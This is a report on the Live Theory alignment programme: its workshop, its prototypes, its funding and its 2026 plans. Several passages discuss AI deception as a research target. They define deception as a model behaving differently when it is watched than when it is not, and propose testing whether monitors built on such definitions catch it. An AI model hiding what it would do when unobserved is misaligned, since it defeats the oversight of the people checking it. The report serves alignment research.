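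In mathematics the right questions are easy to find. OpenAI found the geometry proof by testing its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, which mathematicians had long thought worth solving. Alignment has no comparable collection of precise problems, so human judgement may matter there for longer. Sahil believes it will, because people live with the things that matter to them and AI doesn't. He offered Demski a passage on this for the explainer, but Demski left it out because he couldn't construct a version of the argument he found convincing.

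Sahil always allowed that the period of mild creativity might be short, so the results of 2026 don't show that it never happened. But he gave no minimum length, which makes the forecast hard to disprove. MoSSAIC argues that even a brief period would deserve a lot of thought because of what might follow. That is reasonable, but a brief period also leaves little time to build tools and persuade people to use them.

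Much of the safety case never depended on AI being only mildly creative. Dangers can change form however creative AI is, and may do so faster if AI designs its own successors. More creative systems may also be better at adapting a definition to a new setting. The division of labour between people and AI is more doubtful, because people may struggle to tell what an AI's account of deception has left out. Demski thought Sahil's vision was most relevant if AI was moderately ingenious but poor at defending itself. Now that AI is more than moderately ingenious, the vision depends even more on the disputed claim about self-defence.

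The reader who raised the objection about sensitivity also made a more modest case for Live Theory, which is that language models can help fill in and adapt informal definitions, and that this should slightly improve the chances of success. Researchers could test this with existing AI. They could write one informal account of deception and ask a model to turn it into two definitions, one for a single chatbot and one for a group of cooperating agents. They could then check whether monitors built on these definitions catch known cases of deception that a monitor built on a single fixed definition misses.

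## What came of the workshop, and who funded the work afterwards?

After the workshop in November 2024, the work continued through AI Safety Camp and Groundless. Volunteers and fellows built several prototype AI tools, including one that turns remarks in a research conversation into formal definitions. People have tried that tool at two retreats, but its developer has reported no test of whether it improves research. Later funders offered much more than the workshop's donors had. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, paid $15,000 towards a residency, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $128,000 for Live Theory, though $70,000 of that depended on other people donating.

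### Six days in Blackpool

Sahil scheduled the workshop for 21 to 26 November. Participants would mainly work on Live Theory, building small demonstrations of how AI might change theoretical work. He joked that he would disqualify anyone who built a chatbot. He also planned sessions on opportunity modelling, and wanted participants to sit in on experienced alignment researchers' meetings and look for ways to help. He required only open-mindedness and integrity of participants.

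In one exercise, participants would practise with technology that didn't exist yet. They would record informal wishes, such as a request to make part of a recording private, for a future AI to carry out. Sahil called this "information cryonics". It costs almost nothing and could show what people would ask of such a system, but it couldn't test the harder part, which is whether AI would interpret the wishes correctly.

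In a comment on Sahil's appeal, Prasad announced the workshop's "successful conclusion" and linked to a report. Groundless lists an 18-minute article on the workshop by a colleague named Harshit, which may be the same report. Neither the comment nor the list entry covers how many people came, what they built or which hypotheses they tested.

Sahil also gave a series of talks at CEEALAR during its "AI Winter Season", and the recordings last five and a half hours. He contrasted connections that grow over time with those between interchangeable parts, and asked what kind of self would want to preserve itself. The list gives no date for the talks, so they may not have been part of the workshop.

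### From Blackpool to AI Safety Camp

The Autostructures project at the camp ran from January to April 2025. AI Safety Camp (2025) lists twelve team members, with Sahil and Murray Buchanan as co-leads and Prasad as one of two facilitators. Sahil had probably planned the project before the workshop began, going by the camp's usual timetable, so it looks more like the next step in an existing plan than a result of the workshop.

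In the first phase, the teams designed interfaces to get used to the approach. In the second, they moved on to theory and worked with causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show how things influence one another. For example, new roads attract traffic, and more traffic leads to demand for new roads. The teams used CatColab, a program for building formal models, and pursued four sub-projects:

- Extraction looked at how AI could draw formal structures out of conversations and other informal sources.
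- Composition looked at how AI could combine existing formal models, so that researchers from different fields could work together more easily.
- Modification developed ways to change a model that depend on its context. An ordinary mathematical operation might reverse every arrow in a diagram, whatever the arrows meant.
- Distribution aimed to build a wiki that would explain formal work differently to each reader and use their feedback to improve the original.

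The camp's summary describes what the teams attempted, but not how well their tools worked. The number of prototypes is also uncertain. Groundless counts eight from the first phase, while *Autostructures craftsmanship in the age of vibes*, a call for volunteers for the following year, gives a total of ten, which may include work from the second phase. Either number is respectable for a dozen volunteers in four months, though neither shows whether the prototypes were useful.

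Four of the team continued their work through a fellowship with Groundless. The group's name refers to its aim of approaching alignment without fixed foundations. It holds that moral values and factual claims depend on their relations to other things, a view it connects with the Buddhist idea of dependent origination. It therefore wants people to keep responding to AI as it changes, and doesn't expect a permanent solution. One of its main worries is that deception could spread through everyday infrastructure until people no longer know what to trust, even if no single AI takes control.

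### Live Conversational Threads

One of the fellows, Aditya Adiga, built a tool that comes close to the original idea of a formalism-prompt. Adiga (2025), in *Live Conversational Threads*, explains how a group can keep a promising but vague idea and make it precise later:

1. As people talk, the tool divides the conversation into threads and displays the relationships between them, including any tangents.
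2. Users mark a point that may contain an insight.
3. Someone who wants to use the insight brings a particular context, such as their area of research.
4. AI produces a formalism for that context. A different user can get a different formalism from the same point.

Adiga's example is an insight about deception that interests both a researcher who studies the inside of models and one who tests their behaviour. Suppose the insight was "deception means hiding what you would do if nobody were checking". This remark could help both researchers, but a definition written for one wouldn't be much use to the other. The first might receive a definition that compares the plan inside the network with the plan the model describes. The second might receive one that compares how the model behaves when it has been told that someone is watching with how it behaves when it hasn't.

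The post's subtitle is "Not an AI Notetaker". Adiga thinks people who treat AI as an answering machine become passive and trust it too much. This could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence over society. Adiga proposes putting AI in the background, like the internet during a video call, so that people pay attention to one another.

But an AI in the background still decides where one thread ends and another begins, and people who take it for granted may not notice a thread it missed. Adiga accepts that some people must constantly check what happens "underneath the hood", and refers readers to another fellow's project for that purpose.

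The case for marking vague ideas rests partly on what Terence Tao calls the post-rigorous stage of mathematics, in which mathematicians reason mainly by intuition and then translate the result into formal language, "possibly incorrectly". These mathematicians have spent years on formal work, which helps them repair a bad translation. Someone who receives a formalism from AI may not have that training. The tool's mathematics is also unreliable, since Adiga says only that its validity and quality should improve over time.

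By November 2025 there was a public demonstration of an early, unfinished version, and anyone could download the code. People had tried the prototype at an alignment retreat in Ooty, in southern India, and at a retreat run by PIBBSS, a research organisation that studies intelligence in biological and social systems. Adiga thanks them for their feedback but doesn't report how many there were or whether they used any of the formalisms afterwards. A fairly easy way to find out more would be to give one group the tool and another an ordinary transcript, then ask both a month later which ideas they had developed.

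### Two more prototypes and a proposal

Jayson Amati's project, called Vibe Decoding or Live Discernment, is meant to help people recognise AI output that seems relevant but isn't. It shows the reader how relevance is decided at each step of an argument. This would be valuable if AI produced more formal arguments than anyone could read. It would also address the main weakness of Live Conversational Threads, which can produce a valid definition that misses the point. But if AI also helps to judge relevance, users will need a way to check that judgement.

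Aayush Kucheria and Kuil Schoneveld worked on the Soloware platform, where people would share ways of viewing a text. Someone who liked a designer's layout could have their own AI borrow from it, and the platform would credit the designer. The 2026 plans include a similar platform for exchanging ways to view and interpret documents, probably a continuation of the same project.

The fellows demonstrated both prototypes, along with Live Conversational Threads, in a nearly two-hour video. The video is good evidence that they built something, but not that anyone outside the group used either prototype. Groundless lists no evaluation of either prototype.

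Live Governance, a proposal by another of Sahil's collaborators to apply Live Theory to law, is at a much earlier stage. Local customs reflect the knowledge of the people who follow them but are hard for outsiders to adopt, while national laws apply everywhere but give most people little say. The collaborator hopes AI could ease this trade-off by adapting laws to local circumstances and relaying local experience to lawmakers.

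In the main example, AI assistants notice that the trees in one park are giving several people in a city severe hay fever. The assistants put these people in touch with each other and help them estimate the health effects, compare the costs and benefits of replanting, and write a proposal for the council. This is a plausible use of AI, although the assistants would need permission to share medical information. It is less radical than the theory behind it, because the council still makes one decision for everyone. The example shows how AI could help people lobby, but not how a law could vary from place to place and still be fair.

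The collaborator gives no more detail, to avoid suggesting that the solutions are already clear. Live Governance is therefore a proposal, with nothing yet to use or evaluate. The collaborator thanks someone called Blake, whose generosity allowed more time for the work, but doesn't give a surname or an amount.

### The 2025 residency

The fellows had worked on their prototypes from different places, and Prasad wanted to bring them together for three or four weeks, probably in India. In *Groundless Alignment Residency 2025*, Prasad (2025) asked for $30,000 on Manifund to cover accommodation, food, travel, visas, a cook and logistics staff. The fellows would combine the three projects and turn the prototypes into polished products.

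The appeal raised $15,000, all of it from Ngo, and Prasad received the money. Ngo publicly explained the grant in one sentence, "I'm very excited about the groundless agenda." Manifund expects regrantors to give written reasons, and this only loosely meets that expectation. Austin Chen approved the grant for Manifund as part of its work to build up the field of AI safety.

Prasad had warned that with too little money some fellows might not be able to come, which would leave gaps in what they were building. The call for the 2026 round mentions a paid three-month fellowship and a residency for people who had completed the camp, so the residency did go ahead in some form. The call doesn't mention how long the residency lasted or how many fellows attended. All three projects appear in the 2026 plans as tools still in development, so the fellows probably hadn't produced the polished products that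 Prasad described.

It is unclear who paid for the fellowship. Groundless thanks the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Good Forever and Manifund as previous funders, but doesn't say what each gave or when.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation

The largest sum came from a process that advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators took part, with six on the Main Track and three each on the Fairness and Freedom Tracks. They estimated how much good each additional dollar given to an applicant would do. For example, an evaluator might value a project's second $50,000 half as much as its first. Tallinn decided how much to rely on each evaluator, and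 the fund's software used these judgements to suggest grants, which he could adjust.

The fund recommended $128,000 for Live Theory, with $69,000 from the Main Track and $59,000 from the Freedom Track. That is about fifteen times what the workshop raised, but less than 0.4% of the $34.33 million the fund recommended in the round. The money was for general support, so it could pay for any part of the programme. Epistea, a Czech nonprofit, would receive it on Live Theory's behalf.

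The $128,000 included a $30,000 speculation grant, which the fund awards before a round is complete and then counts towards the final recommendation. It also included a matching pledge of up to $70,000, so the full amount was not guaranteed. Tallinn would add a dollar for every dollar that Live Theory raised elsewhere by 31 December 2025. If outside donors gave $20,000, for instance, Tallinn would add only $20,000 of the $70,000.

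| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Ngo, for the residency | $15,000 | Raised on Manifund |
| Speculation grant | $30,000 | Awarded early and probably paid |
| Rest of the unconditional recommendation | $28,000 | Recommended, with no confirmation of payment |
| Matching pledge | Up to $70,000 | Conditional on equal outside donations |

The $28,000 is the total minus the other two parts, assuming the parts don't overlap. The fund had already distributed most of the round's speculation grants, so it had probably paid this one. The fund warned that some other recommendations might never become grants, for example because of practical difficulties. Live Theory could therefore have received as little as $30,000 from the round, or the full $128,000 if it raised another $70,000 itself.

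There is no public confirmation that Live Theory claimed the match. Ngo's donation might have counted towards it, but that money went to Prasad, not Epistea. Live Theory may have accepted the condition because the process favoured applicants who took some of their funding as a matching pledge.

The recommendation shows that at least one evaluator on each of two tracks thought Live Theory worth funding. It isn't evidence of broad agreement, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator. A simulated evaluator based on everyone's average views recommended nothing for Live Theory, but it also recommended nothing for MIRI, which was in line for $1.6 million, so a zero isn't a strong sign of disapproval. The fund published totals for each track but no reasons for individual projects, so a later donor couldn't tell who had favoured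 Live Theory or why.

### The 2026 round

Groundless (2025) advertised three projects for the next AI Safety Camp, from January to April 2026. Schoneveld and Sahil were to lead a second round of Autostructures, with up to about 20 volunteers and the possibility of paid work afterwards. The second project was MoSSAIC. The third, AI 2037, would examine the claim that AI will keep struggling to have "integrity" for some time, even as it becomes more intelligent and better at acting on its own. Participants would collect evidence on both sides and make specific bets and forecasts, which would give critics something definite to check, unlike Sahil's forecast of a period of mild creativity.

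The call for Autostructures volunteers was unclear, a problem Live Theory has had before. One reader couldn't tell whether it was for a scholarship, a fellowship or an internship. An organiser added the word "volunteer" and pointed out where the other details were, but the reader replied that having to search for basic facts was annoying and made them much more likely to click away. Losing people who might have been interested could hurt the programme, which depends on volunteers and donors.

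MoSSAIC has had the most recognition from outside the group. ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, accepted the paper, and BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, included it in its technical course. The project's researchers also presented a poster at a 2025 conference in Tokyo. This suggests that others in the field find the argument about changing dangers worth teaching and discussing, but it isn't evidence that Live Theory can solve the problem. Groundless's undated list of outputs includes nothing labelled as a result of the 2026 camp.
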